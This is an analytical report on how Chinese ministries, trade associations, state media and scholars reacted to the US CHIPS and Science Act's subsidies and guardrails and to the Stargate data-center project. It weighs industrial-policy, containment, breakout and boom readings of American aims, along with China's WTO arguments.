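# Chinese Official and Expert Reactions to the CHIPS and Science Act and American AI Data-Center Projects

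## The American projects, the Chinese speakers and four ways to read the buildup

On 9 August 2022 President Joe Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act (the CHIPS Act), a law that subsidizes semiconductor factories in the United States and limits what companies that take the money may build in China. On 21 January 2025 the AI company OpenAI and three partners announced Stargate, a privately funded plan to put up to $500 billion into American data centers. Compute connects the factories and the data centers. It is the processing capacity that specialized chips in data centers supply, and nobody can train or run a large AI model without it.

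Chinese officials, trade bodies, journalists, scholars and executives have commented on the American effort since July 2022, but they disagree about Washington's aims. Some describe ordinary industrial policy, while others see an attempt to hold China back, a bid for a lead that nobody could close, or a speculative boom. Telling these views apart requires knowing what the American measures contain and how much authority each speaker has.

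### The CHIPS Act's money

The United States had about 37 percent of the world's chip fabrication capacity in 1990 and roughly 10 percent in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Much of the new construction in between took place in Taiwan and South Korea. Congress wanted to bring some chip fabrication back, a policy called onshoring, and some members also wanted the chips in American weapons to come from American plants.

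The law provides $52.7 billion, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary. Of that, $39 billion is for grants, loans and loan guarantees to companies that build or expand factories, and most of the rest pays for research. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had promised 19 companies $30.7 billion in awards for 40 projects, plus $5.5 billion in loans. About 59 percent of the award money was for leading-edge logic chips (processors, including those for AI) and about 20 percent for leading-edge memory. Only a tenth was for current-generation chips and mature-node chips, the older types used in cars, appliances and industrial equipment. The department pays as firms reach agreed milestones, so payments lag behind awards. Manufacturing Dive, citing the Government Accountability Office's 2026 review, put payments at $13.1 billion.

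The tax credit gets less attention than the grants and may be worth more to a builder. Samsung's grant of about $4.7 billion came to 12.8 percent of the $37 billion it expected to spend in Texas. The credit began at 25 percent of qualifying capital spending, and a 2025 budget law raised it to 35 percent, so a firm that spends $10 billion in qualifying costs on a plant can claim $3.5 billion. According to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that runs the factory program, a payment option makes the credit effectively refundable, so a firm that owes little tax still receives the full value. To qualify, a builder must start construction before 31 December 2026.

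American officials themselves called the CHIPS Act industrial policy. Kei Koizumi, a White House science official under Biden, recalled in The Wire China's *Kei Koizumi on the U.S.-China AI Competition* that the president and others used the term, and compared the law to what Japan, China and Korea "had been doing all along." He also called some domestic chip production a national security imperative. The Belfer Center's *Beyond Rhetoric* (2025) treats the law as a sharp break with decades of American economic policy. The Trump administration went further in August 2025, when it turned $8.9 billion of Intel's funding into a 9.9 percent government stake in the company. The program's American sponsors would therefore not dispute a Chinese speaker's description of it as state-led industrial policy.

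### The guardrails

The conditions on recipients are more contentious. NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) sets out these "guardrails" in detail. The Commerce Department published it as a final rule on 25 September 2023.

The rule binds the company that takes the money and the other members of its corporate group, which the statute defines by an 80 percent ownership threshold. For ten years from the date of the award, none of them may make a significant transaction that materially expands chip manufacturing capacity in a "foreign country of concern." That category covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but China is the one that matters to the chip industry. Manufacturing here includes making wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are built), fabricating the chips and packaging them.

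A material expansion adds a new cleanroom, production line or other physical space that raises capacity by more than 5 percent over the level set in the firm's agreement with the department. Several small additions count together toward that threshold. New machines in an existing cleanroom do not count, because companies persuaded NIST that factories must replace equipment constantly to stay competitive. The September text covered only existing plants, so in December 2023 NIST amended the definition to include building any new chip plant.

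The rule sets less strict limits on mature-node chips, which it calls legacy semiconductors. Logic chips count as legacy if they belong to the 28-nanometer generation or an older one and use the older flat transistor design. DRAM counts if its half-pitch (a measure of how tightly the circuits sit) is above 18 nanometers, and NAND flash counts if it has fewer than 128 layers. Some chips, including radiation-hardened and quantum chips, are excluded however old the process because the department considers them critical to national security. An existing legacy plant may expand modestly. A larger expansion, or a new legacy plant, is lawful only if at least 85 percent of the plant's output by value goes into final products used or consumed in the host market.

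For example, suppose a firm takes a $1 billion award and already runs a factory in China with an agreed capacity of 1 million wafer starts a year.

If the factory makes advanced 14-nanometer chips, the firm can add a cleanroom for 40,000 more wafers, because that raises capacity by only 4 percent. If it adds a line for another 20,000 three years later, the total increase reaches 6 percent and the firm has broken the agreement. It then owes the government the whole $1 billion with interest, regardless of the size of the breach.

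If the same factory makes 40-nanometer chips for cars, it can add the extra 60,000 wafers. Adding 100,000 without prior plans would be a "significant renovation," which means an unplanned addition of 10 percent or more. The plant would then no longer count as an existing facility and would have to meet the 85 percent test. If its output were worth $500 million a year, at least $425 million of that would have to go into goods that stay in China. A chip that a Shenzhen factory solders into a washing machine for export to Germany would not count toward that amount. Chipmakers objected that they often cannot tell where their products end up and asked to count the place of first shipment instead, but NIST refused.

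The firm must report such plans in advance, even when it believes an exception applies. The Secretary of Commerce has 90 days to make an initial ruling, which the firm can ask to have reconsidered. If the final ruling goes against the firm, it must abandon the project. The Secretary may waive some or all of the repayment if the firm signs and complies with an agreement that reduces the security risk. A separate clause, also enforced through repayment, bars recipients from joint research or technology licensing with Chinese entities in sensitive fields.

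NIST expected the expansion limits to affect fewer than ten companies, all of which could keep running their existing plants. The limits are narrow, at least compared with the export controls of October 2022, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. But both sides of the later argument can quote NIST's text. NIST wrote that the limits would probably push new capacity to other countries, which is a commercial effect. It defended the 85 percent threshold partly by arguing that cheap legacy chips from China could undercut American producers and leave the American military dependent on Chinese supply. It set the memory thresholds to match the export controls, and it said that the research clause should reach further than those controls do. Someone in Beijing who suspects that the subsidy program and the export controls belong to one policy could easily find support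 in the text.

### Stargate as announced

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that intends to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting immediately with $100 billion. The first equity investors were OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, which S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) identifies as an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates. SoftBank took responsibility for finances and OpenAI for operations, with SoftBank's Masayoshi Son as chairman. Arm, Microsoft and Nvidia joined as technology partners. Construction had already begun in Texas.

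The sum is almost thirteen times the CHIPS Act's $39 billion for factories, but it was a statement of intent, and no legislature had appropriated the money. The government's role at the announcement was to lend its authority. *What is the 'Stargate' AI project?* (Nolan, 2025) reported that President Trump presented the project at the White House alongside Son, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Larry Ellison of Oracle.

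OpenAI's announcement said the project would "secure American leadership in AI," create hundreds of thousands of jobs and support the country's reindustrialization. It also promised a "strategic capability" to protect the security of America and its allies. It linked the project to artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI said it would develop for the benefit of all humanity. Nearly every later Chinese interpretation has some support in the announcement. But OpenAI had an obvious reason to sound patriotic on the second day of a new administration, so the wording is weaker evidence of American strategy than the text of a federal rule.

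### Who speaks in China, and for whom

The ministries are the highest Chinese authorities to have commented on most matters involving chips and data centers. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) speaks for the government on trade and runs its trade investigations, so a formal MOFCOM notice can open a case against American goods. The Foreign Ministry speaks for the government on relations with other states. Its spokespeople hold regular briefings, and much of what they say about American technology policy consists of stock replies to reporters. Prepared statements and briefing answers are both official, but prepared statements are usually more informative.

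State media need more careful reading. *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and Xinhua is the state news agency. When Xinhua carries a ministry's statement, it has the ministry's authority. When Xinhua or *People's Daily* publishes its own commentary, the piece reflects a line that the leadership is content to see in print. It carries less weight than a government position but more than one journalist's opinion. The *Global Times*, a tabloid in the *People's Daily* group, is more strident and nationalist. Foreign reporters quote it often, partly for its striking language. Many of its articles are compilations of remarks from Chinese academics and analysts, who speak only for themselves.

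The China Semiconductor Industry Association (CSIA) represents the country's chip companies. It cannot make policy, and like other Chinese trade associations it works under state guidance, so its protests may match the government's. They also reflect a commercial interest, because its members compete with the firms that Washington subsidizes.

State think tanks such as the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which has ties to the Ministry of State Security, write for both officials and the public. Their publications may show what officials read, but not what they have decided. University scholars generally have more freedom and less access, although some advise the government. Company executives speak to investors, customers and regulators at once, so their warnings about American strength may also be requests for subsidies.

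Ministry statements are therefore a much better guide to Beijing's position than party and state commentary, which ranks second. Associations and state think tanks come third, and individual scholars, *Global Times* pieces and executives come last. The order is closer to the reverse for judging whether an American data center will get enough electricity, because a power engineer or a cloud executive probably knows more about that than a Foreign Ministry spokesperson.

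Even the most authoritative statement is imperfect evidence of what the speaker believes, because governments choose words for their effect. A ministry preparing a trade complaint will talk about discriminatory subsidies, since trade law provides a remedy for those but not for a rival's ambition. A diplomat addressing South Korea or the Netherlands, whose firms the US government wants on its side, has reason to stress the damage to global supply chains. Censorship limits what scholars and journalists publish. Silence is especially hard to interpret, because leaders who feared an American breakthrough in AI might not want to reveal that they felt behind. Actions that require sacrifice, and private or internal documents when they become available, can partly correct for these problems.

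### Four readings and the wording that marks them

The Chinese comments fit fairly well into four readings of American motives. The industrial-policy reading is that Washington mainly wants factories, jobs and market share. The containment reading is that it mainly wants to slow China's technological development. The breakout reading is that it is using chips and compute to gain a lead so large that others could not catch up. The boom reading is that investors are driving the data-center buildup, which may exceed what power supply, finance or demand can support.

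Speakers rarely label themselves, so the classification has to rest on wording. The table sets out what counts.

| Reading | Aim attributed to Washington | Time horizon | Remedy demanded | Military power or superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial policy | Bring production and jobs home, take market share | An investment cycle, up to about a decade | End discriminatory subsidies, obey trade rules, or match the spending | Absent or incidental |
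| Containment | Keep China behind or cut it out of supply chains | Open-ended | Lift the restrictions; build Chinese substitutes | "National security" appears, usually as a pretext |
| Breakout | Reach a decisive lead before anyone can respond | A closing window, after which it is too late | Crash programs, deterrence, or an agreement to limit the race | Central to the argument |
| Boom | Little strategic aim; investors chase returns | Until financing or demand gives out | Caution, and no copying of American spending | Absent, or dismissed as sales talk |

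The statements that are hard to classify mostly fall between containment and breakout. A statement fits the breakout reading only if it includes some idea of a point of no return. The word "hegemony," which is common in Chinese official language, is not enough, because a speaker can accuse Washington of defending its dominance without believing that a particular technology is about to make that dominance irreversible. Mentioning an "AI race" is not enough either, since companies also race for customers.

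The two American projects also support different readings. The CHIPS Act's guardrails directly restrict building in China, so a speaker can call them containment without further argument. Calling Stargate containment takes an additional claim, because a data center in Texas restricts nobody in China. The speaker might add, for instance, that the same government withholds the chips China would need for its own data centers. Reading the CHIPS Act as a breakout also takes more argument, since the speaker has to claim that more American factories will lead to more AI chips and then to a decisive lead in AI, and most factories take years to build.

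A statement can support more than one reading, and many support only a weak judgment. In *Behind America's New AI Policy*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University lists permitting, grid capacity and power supply as the bottlenecks that Washington wants to clear, and describes a 100 percent tariff on imported chips as a way to force changes in global supply chains. Those passages fit the industrial-policy reading, with coercion added, but they don't mention a decisive lead.

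### When an American text makes the security case

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) set out something very close to the breakout reading in March 2025, so the idea is not a Chinese invention. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. None of them was setting government policy, but people in Washington and Beijing had reason to read the paper.

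They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and argue that a state with sole control of it might gain a "strategic monopoly", meaning enough power to upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to its will. They worry most about this happening through AI that does AI research without human help, which could compress a decade of progress into a year. An early lead might then last for years or indefinitely, and this point of no return separates breakout from containment.

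Their case for domestic chip factories is part of the same argument. The West depends on Taiwan for high-end AI chips, they write, and many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion within a decade in double digits. In an invasion, the West would lose much more AI capacity than China, which by their account spends the equivalent of a CHIPS Act on its own chip industry every year. Because plants cost more to build at home, they want governments to cover the difference with subsidies. They liken this to uranium enrichment at Oak Ridge during the Manhattan Project. They say little about jobs or market share. A Chinese analyst who took the paper as a guide to American thinking would conclude that a subsidized chip factory in Arizona is primarily a security measure.

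*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, argues against an American dash for superintelligence and criticizes a proposed Manhattan Project to build it. The proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The paper predicts that rivals such as China would sabotage such a project, first through espionage and cyberattacks and in the extreme by striking data centers. It expects that threat to deter any state from trying, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a first strike, and it recommends domestic chip production as insurance during the resulting standoff. The paper therefore supports the claim that Americans connect chip factories with national security, but it does not show that Washington has adopted a plan for breakout, which it advises against.

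Their reasoning comes close to what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own security make another feel less secure and prompt it to respond in kind. The political scientist John Herz named it in 1950. It can arise even when neither side has aggressive intentions. Robert Jervis later argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when defensive preparations look the same as offensive ones. Defensive and offensive preparations are hard to tell apart in the case of chips and data centers. A factory that protects the United States against the loss of Taiwan can also supply the processors for an American bid for AI supremacy. An observer in Beijing cannot tell from the building which purpose will matter more, and American observers have the same difficulty with Chinese factories.

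## Beijing's response to the CHIPS and Science Act in July and August 2022

China first objected while the bill was still in Congress. Its embassy in Washington opposed the bill as a sign of "cold war mentality," according to Reuters' *US Congress passes bill to boost chip production* (2022). Congress passed the bill on 28 July 2022, and China's Ministry of Commerce responded the next day. The Foreign Ministry and two national trade bodies responded on 10 August, the day after President Biden signed the law. The China Semiconductor Industry Association followed on 17 August, and the Ministry of Commerce commented again on 18 August.

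Beijing objected to both the money for American factories and the guardrails on building in China. Objecting mainly to the money would fit a reading of the act as industrial policy, while objecting mainly to the guardrails would fit a reading of it as containment.

### From concern to firm opposition

MOFCOM's July statement, as reported in Xinhua's *US chips bill will disrupt global trade* (2022), called the bill "a typical differentiated industry supporting policy" with huge subsidies for American chipmakers. It said the provisions restricting companies' normal business in China would distort the global chip supply chain and disrupt trade. MOFCOM asked Washington to implement the bill in line with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules and the principles of openness, transparency and non-discrimination, and said it would take "strong measures" when necessary.

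In its statement, MOFCOM attributed the damage to the bill's provisions on China. It called the subsidies huge but did not say what harm they would do. Its request was also mild. It asked Washington to implement the bill according to WTO rules, which implies that Washington could do so.

The English versions differ a little in tone. *U.S. chip act should be in compliance with WTO's relevant requirements* (2022), from the state broadcaster CGTN, says China is "highly concerned," the usual English translation of 高度关注, a stock phrase that can also mean following something closely. It also describes China as taking "measures," without the word "strong." The odd word "differentiated" probably means that the policy favors one sector or group of firms over others.

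On 10 August a Bloomberg reporter raised the new law at the end of the Foreign Ministry's briefing. In the official English transcript, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on August 10, 2022* (2022), Wang first refers to the position that the "competent authorities" had already stated. He then said that the law combined huge subsidies with limits on companies' investment and trade in China, and that China was "firmly against that." His harshest criticism was of the "so-called 'protection measures,'" almost certainly the guardrails, which he called another example of American "economic coercion." But he also said that how the United States develops itself is its "own business," as long as it follows WTO rules and puts up no barriers to normal exchange with China.

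So Wang applied the charge of coercion only to the guardrails. But *China condemns 'unfair' US chip bill* (Cheng and Ma, 2022), published in the state newspaper China Daily, reported him as saying that the legislation itself was an example of economic coercion. A foreign reader who relied on the newspaper would have thought that Beijing considered the chip subsidies coercive.

Two trade bodies, the China Council for the Promotion of International Trade (CCPIT) and the China Chamber of International Commerce, objected directly to the subsidies. According to Asia News Network's *New US chip subsidy bill poses threat to global economy* (2022), their joint statement called the law "a typical industry-specific subsidy" that broke the WTO's non-discrimination principle. The word "specific" was probably deliberate, since it is a term from the WTO's subsidy rules. They also complained that the law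 singled out particular countries and forced companies to rearrange their global plans.

They also thought, with some reason, that the law defined "country of concern" too broadly. *Chip Security* (Kim 2025), a legal analysis of the Act, notes that the definition covers China and three other countries, and that the Secretary of Commerce can add any country whose conduct the Secretary judges harmful to American security or foreign policy. On 29 August, according to China Daily, CCPIT spokesman Sun Xiao said that the law would also hurt American firms, and the two bodies called on Chinese and American businesses to work together against its effects.

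The CSIA published its protest in Chinese and English on 17 August. Che reported in *Tech war* that the association, which then had 744 member firms, was "deeply saddened," predicted "chaos" in the global industry and told the United States to "correct its mistakes." It invoked the WTO and the charter of the World Semiconductor Council, where the chip associations of the main producing economies meet. The next day the CSIA's vice chairman, Yu Xiekang, said that parts of the law clearly discriminated against China, according to Bloomberg's *China Attacks US Chip Handouts While Warning of Market Slowdown* (2022).

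The associations may not have been speaking for themselves. Georgetown University's CSET translated similar protests from December 2024 in *Four Chinese Industry Associations Issue Statements Condemning U.S. Sanctions*, which advises readers to treat such coordinated statements as a sign of the leadership's concerns. The August 2022 protests share so much vocabulary with the ministries' statements that they add little independent evidence.

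On 18 August, MOFCOM spokesperson Shu Jueting mostly repeated the ministry's July text. According to SHINE's *China strongly opposes U.S. chips bill*, she again asked Washington to implement the law according to WTO rules and said that China "firmly opposes" the bill. She also called the provisions on China "discriminatory," whereas the July text had treated non-discrimination as a standard for Washington to meet. Two other reports, Global Times' *Chinese ministry says US chip law violates international trade rules* (2022) and Zhong (2022), in *Commerce Ministry speaks out against US export controls*, contain a harsher sentence, in which Shu said that the clauses restricting business in China seriously violated "market laws and international economic and trade rules."

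"Market laws" probably refers to the way markets work. The China Semiconductor Industry Association's *中国半导体行业协会:支持在中国发展的内外资半导体企业,依据世贸组织规则,维护自身合法权益* (2025), from January of that year, has similar language in Chinese and uses the word 规律, which means a regularity, as in the law of supply and demand, rather than a statute. The threat at the end of Shu's remarks also changed little. Reuters' *China opposes U.S. chip act, to take measures to safeguard rights* (2022) has "forceful measures" where Xinhua had "strong measures" in July, and these look like two translations of one phrase.

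The signing of the law explains some of the hardening, but Beijing may also have sharpened its language about the Act because relations in general were getting worse. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan in early August, and Wang spent much of the 10 August briefing condemning the trip. New American export controls on chip-design software took effect on 15 August, and Shu attacked both the controls and the CHIPS Act at the same briefing.

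### Why the guardrails mattered more than the money

Most of the two ministries' objections in July and August were to the guardrails rather than the $39 billion for factories. They tied their complaints of discrimination and coercion to the clauses on China, and Wang conceded that Americans could develop their industry as they liked.

Without subsidies, Samsung and TSMC would have had no reason to accept limits on their Chinese plants. That gave Beijing a reason to dislike the subsidies even if it did not object to industrial policy in general. The trade bodies' complaint about the subsidies themselves became more important in January 2025, when Chinese makers of mature-node chips asked China's Ministry of Commerce for trade investigations.

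Containment is the better reading of the official position in the summer of 2022, although the ministries mostly used the vocabulary of trade policy. Nothing in their remarks on the Act suggests breakout. Neither ministry connected the law with AI or military power, and Wang did not complain of a lead that China could never close. He ended by saying that no restriction would hold back China's technological progress, though that may have been bravado.

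### The case China could have made at the WTO

China invoked two WTO agreements relevant to the CHIPS Act at a meeting of the WTO's subsidies committee on 25 October 2022, according to Kanth's report for the advocacy group Third World Network, *WTO* (2022), which quotes from China's statement. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) forbids discrimination between members' goods, and the Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures limits what governments may pay their industries.

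The subsidies agreement prohibits any subsidy that depends on exporting or on using domestic instead of imported goods. Other subsidies to a specific industry are "actionable," meaning that another member can challenge them but must prove harm, such as lost exports. In *The U.S. CHIPS and Science Act of 2022*, Qureshi (2024), who teaches law at Peking University, has no doubt that the CHIPS money is specific to one industry. Qureshi also cites as precedent a long dispute over research funding and tax breaks for American aircraft makers, which the United States lost.

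Harm would have been difficult to prove in 2022, though, because the Commerce Department did not announce its first award until December 2023. China told the committee that firms had already canceled or paused projects in other countries because they expected American money. It also argued that part of the funding was prohibited because the law's criteria for "critical manufacturing industry" amounted to a domestic-content requirement. If a panel had agreed, China would not have needed to show any harm.

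The discrimination claim rests on the most-favored-nation rule in Article I of the GATT. When a WTO member gives an advantage to a product from one country, it must give the same advantage, immediately and unconditionally, to like products from every other member. China argued that the guardrails would lead companies to treat chips bound for China worse than chips bound for other members. In Kim's version of the claim, the discrimination is that chipmakers from Taiwan and South Korea can receive American grants but Chinese chipmakers can't.

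Kim cites *Canada—Autos*, a dispute that the WTO's highest court, the Appellate Body, decided in 2000, to answer a possible American defense that the rule protects products while the Act chooses among manufacturers. Canada had exempted some imported cars from duty on terms that did not mention their origin. But the exporters had to have ties to particular manufacturers or importers in Canada, so in practice only cars from certain countries benefited. The Appellate Body ruled that this was discrimination in fact.

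The precedent is not an exact match because Canada's exemption applied to goods crossing a border. A CHIPS grant pays for a factory in Arizona or Texas, and the chips made there are American products regardless of who owns the factory. A panel could still accept Kim's argument, but it would have to extend the precedent. China's further claim, that the guardrails are a quantitative restriction on trade banned by Article XI, looks weaker because the guardrails limit factory construction and do not restrict shipments.

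The United States would have invoked national security in its defense. Article XXI of the GATT allows a member to take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in a war or "other emergency in international relations." Washington's position is that national security issues are "political matters not susceptible to review" by the WTO, as it stated in January 2023 in reply to a Chinese complaint about export controls.

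WTO panels have repeatedly rejected that view. In December 2022 the panel on American steel and aluminum tariffs held that an emergency must be at least comparable to war in its effect on international relations. Kim concludes that the CHIPS Act would fail this test. Nobody has settled whether Article XXI applies to the subsidies agreement, though Qureshi thinks it does in principle.

Even a clear win at the WTO would probably have changed little. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to function properly since 2019, so a losing country can keep a panel's report from becoming binding by appealing it. Qureshi thinks the United States would be unlikely to obey an adverse ruling on chips anyway.

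### What China did in Geneva

Beijing had threatened strong measures, but in late August the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reported that analysts thought it had few effective options because its chip industry relied so heavily on imported technology and equipment. In December 2022, China filed a WTO case against the export controls that Washington had imposed in October, but the complaint did not include the CHIPS Act.

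In March 2024 China challenged the electric-vehicle tax credits in a different American subsidy law, the Inflation Reduction Act, which Biden had signed a week after the CHIPS Act. A WTO panel report of 30 January 2026 found that the clean-energy subsidies at issue broke WTO rules and called on the United States to withdraw them, according to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the WTO Panel Ruling*. The electric-vehicle credits were easier to challenge because they explicitly required final assembly in North America and set quotas for local battery parts. In 2025 Kim still discussed a case against the CHIPS Act as hypothetical.

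China took its complaints about the CHIPS Act to WTO committees. Members can question each other's policies there, but the committees don't issue rulings. According to Kanth (2022) in *Trade*, the Chinese delegation objected at the Council for Trade in Goods on 24 November 2022 that subsidized firms would have to "disengage certain business activities with China." It also attacked the requirement to notify Washington of planned expansions in China, and asked how deeply the American government meant to intervene in companies' decisions.

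China's delegation put the law's chip subsidies at $78 billion, roughly the sum of the $52.7 billion in funding and the $25 billion that the Congressional Budget Office expected the tax credit to cost. It compared this total with an estimate by the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD) that the 21 largest chip firms had received over $50 billion between 2014 and 2018, and said the new American subsidies exceeded that amount by more than half.

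However, the OECD's figure covers five years and averages at least $10 billion a year, whereas the budget estimates for the CHIPS Act run to 2031. Spread over the nine years from 2023, $78 billion would come to a little under $9 billion a year, which is still a large amount for a single government.

The Commerce Department proposed its detailed guardrail rules on 21 March 2023. On 2 May, Chinese representatives told the subsidies committee that American chip subsidies were "closely coordinated with export controls," according to *China calls for stronger WTO monitoring of US trade rule violations* (Zhong, 2023). They accused Washington of a Cold War mentality and of bullying in trade. Shen, in the South China Morning Post, also quoted the charge that the subsidies allowed the United States to "interfere with the allocation of market resources."

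The claim about coordination is a containment argument, and the final rule of September 2023 gave it some support. According to Kim, the clause on joint research covers companies on the Commerce Department's export blacklist and restricts technologies including chip technologies already subject to security export controls. A month before the rule appeared, MOFCOM published a report on American compliance with WTO obligations, *美国履行世贸组织规则义务情况报告* (2023). In separate headings, MOFCOM calls the United States a manipulator of double standards in industrial policy and a disrupter of global supply chains.

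### China's own subsidies

China's support for its own chipmakers makes its objections to chip subsidies awkward. Its main state-backed chip fund, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund or "Big Fund," opened a third phase in May 2024 with $47.5 billion, more than the CHIPS Act provides for factories. The fund makes investments rather than grants, but it is only one of the ways China supports its chipmakers.

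At the committee's October 2022 meeting, American diplomats said that China rarely published the legal measures behind its subsidies, although it had promised to do so when it joined the WTO in 2001. The European Union, Britain, Australia and Japan backed them. The EU had itself recently complained to Washington about the new American laws, but it did not repeat those complaints in the committee.

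China's direct answers had little substance. It said that its WTO inquiry point was not required to provide the information Washington wanted, and that it would report its subsidies on time. When the United States and its allies blamed Chinese state support for excess capacity in chips, steel and aluminum, China replied that the problem was cyclical and dated from the 2008 financial crisis. It cited its cuts in steel and aluminum, which did not address the charge about chips.

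The accusation of double standards was more effective. China told the committee that it did not object to industrial policy itself, but that the United States had spent years trying to stop other countries' programs and was now running its own. Some American trade specialists see the same reversal. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations said that Washington had brought more anti-subsidy cases than anyone and then made a "huge pivot" to granting $805 billion in domestic subsidies.

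Washington's hypocrisy doesn't make Chinese subsidies lawful, and pointing it out does little to support the trade bodies' complaint about the money. Their complaint about the guardrails mostly stands, because China can subsidize its own chipmakers heavily and still consistently object when the United States pays companies on condition that they limit what they build in China.

Kanth (2025), in *Trade*, reported that China was still pressing both points at another meeting of the subsidies committee on 29 April 2025. China now named the "guardrail clause" and criticized it as a "non-market-based" condition. It also recalled that in January 2020 the United States and two other members had proposed treating "excessively large subsidies" as harmful unless the government paying them could prove otherwise. China suggested that this standard would require Washington to justify the $7.86 billion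 it had awarded to one American chip company in November 2024. The American delegation answered that it would not apologize for protecting its supply chains against "a problem of China's making."

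## How Chinese scholars and chip specialists explained the law

Chinese scholars and chip specialists focused more than China's ministries did on whether the CHIPS Act would work and how China should respond. The ministries mostly argued that the law was unfair and broke trade rules.

How worried Chinese experts sounded depended partly on their readers. Six days after the signing, Sun Bingyan, who works on technological security at the University of International Relations, and Wang Dong, a professor at Peking University, told an English-speaking audience that the law was "bound to fail" and would be no material barrier to China's chip industry (Sun and Wang, 2022, *U.S. CHIPS Act Serves No One*). Peng Bo, a researcher at MOFCOM's research academy, was nearly as confident in China Daily (Peng, 2022, *Washington move can't stall Chinese chip firms' progress*).

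Articles in Chinese journals were gloomier. In *《2022芯片与科学法》对我国集成电路产业的影响和建议*, published in an electronics journal in September 2022, Zhu Jing of the Beijing Semiconductor Industry Association expected foreign firms to bring less technology and training to China, which would make catching up much harder (Zhu, 2022). In *拜登政府的芯片产业政策*, a study of Biden's chip policy, the Shanghai researchers Zhang and Tang (2023) predicted a short-term loss of foreign investment and skilled staff. The journal articles probably show more accurately what specialists believed, since English-language op-eds are partly meant to discourage Americans.

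### Factories and containment in one law

Zhu thinks the law has two purposes that support each other. The subsidies draw advanced manufacturing back to the United States, and the conditions attached to them keep the same companies from building advanced plants in China. Zhu calls this the first American attempt to hold back China's chip industry through legislation. The Act also funds chip research and authorizes more than $170 billion for other science, including AI and quantum computing. Zhu sees these measures together as a complete system for keeping the American lead.

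Zhao Minghao of Fudan University puts more weight on containment. In *US Chip Containment against China from a Geo-Technological Perspective* (2023), Zhao argues that Washington ultimately wants China's chip technology to stagnate or even regress, which would weaken China in AI and other fields that depend on chips. This policy combines factories at home with an alliance of chip-producing countries abroad. Zhao also acknowledges economic motives, writing that the White House wanted regional chip clusters and well-paid jobs for the middle class.

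Taiwan is central to Peking University professor Lu Feng's explanation in *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States*, which dates from around the start of 2023. Lu discusses Washington's efforts to win over the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC more than the Act itself. In Lu's account, Americans want to revive their own manufacturing, but they also fear losing their chip supply once China takes Taiwan. Lu calls the policy a use of "re-industrialization against China." *Superintelligence Strategy*, an American paper, later gave much the same reason for building chip plants in the United States.

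Zhang and Tang come closest to the industrial-policy reading. They trace American chip policy from the space race to Biden and divide it into domestic support, cooperation with allies and export controls. The CHIPS Act belongs mainly to the first category. Even so, they expect the policies as a whole to push the American and Chinese chip industries apart.

Most of these authors read the law as both industrial policy and containment, and some Americans do too. Scissors (2025), in *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, attributes Washington's renewed interest in industrial policy mainly to "Chinese economic predation." Scissors would prefer to respond by blocking Chinese participation in the supply chains of vital products.

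The breakout reading is nearly absent. Zhao and the two Shanghai authors both cite a September 2022 speech in which Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should seek as large a technological lead as possible, a more ambitious goal than staying a generation or two ahead. But neither article describes a point after which China could no longer recover, and both argue that American pressure may strengthen China's industry in the long run.

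### The claim that Washington copied China

China's planners use the term "whole-nation system" (举国体制) to mean concentrating the state's money, people and institutions on one strategic task, as China did to build its atomic bomb. Zhu writes that other countries have "followed China's example" by using national power to develop chips, and concludes that China's strategy was right all along.

That's a weak argument, because governments can copy a bad policy. It also gets some of the history backwards. Zhang and Tang themselves report that the American government spent about $900 million on chip research between 1958 and 1974, and that the Pentagon bought almost every integrated circuit made in the country in 1962. *China Is the Wrong Industrial Policy Model for the United States*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, also credits Defense Department support for much of the early development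 of semiconductors. Some Chinese scholars look to the West for models. Li and Yu (2023), also at Fudan, write that past experience offers few suitable references for China's "new" whole-nation system, and they turn to mission-driven programs run by governments in developed market economies.

Zhao makes a narrower and better claim, the same charge of double standards that China's delegation made at the WTO. The article quotes Republican senators who wanted to drop "free-market fundamentalism" to respond to Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan for advanced manufacturing. This suggests China provoked the American policy, which is different from saying that Washington copied China's methods.

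Zhang and Tang think the United States has lost its pretext for calling Chinese industrial policy unfair. They see this as politically useful because it gives Beijing a moral basis for stronger measures. Their argument conflicts somewhat with the official complaint, since Beijing has less reason to want Washington to stop its subsidies if they justify Chinese ones.

They criticize the American program with surprisingly free-market arguments. They cite Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that governments can't gather the scattered information that markets use. They point out that Congress designed the subsidies during the chip shortage of 2020 but passed them two years later, when parts of the market already had too many chips. They also expect companies to lobby for the money, and report that Intel hired 39 lobbyists in 2022 in the hope of getting $12 billion.

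All of this also applies to China. Li Panpan, in *Wei Shaojun*, mentions recent corruption cases in the Chinese chip industry in August 2022, and Zhu complains of low-level duplication and scattered resources. Zhang and Tang still recommend a concentrated national program to replace foreign chip technology, but they don't explain why Chinese planners would avoid Hayek's problem.

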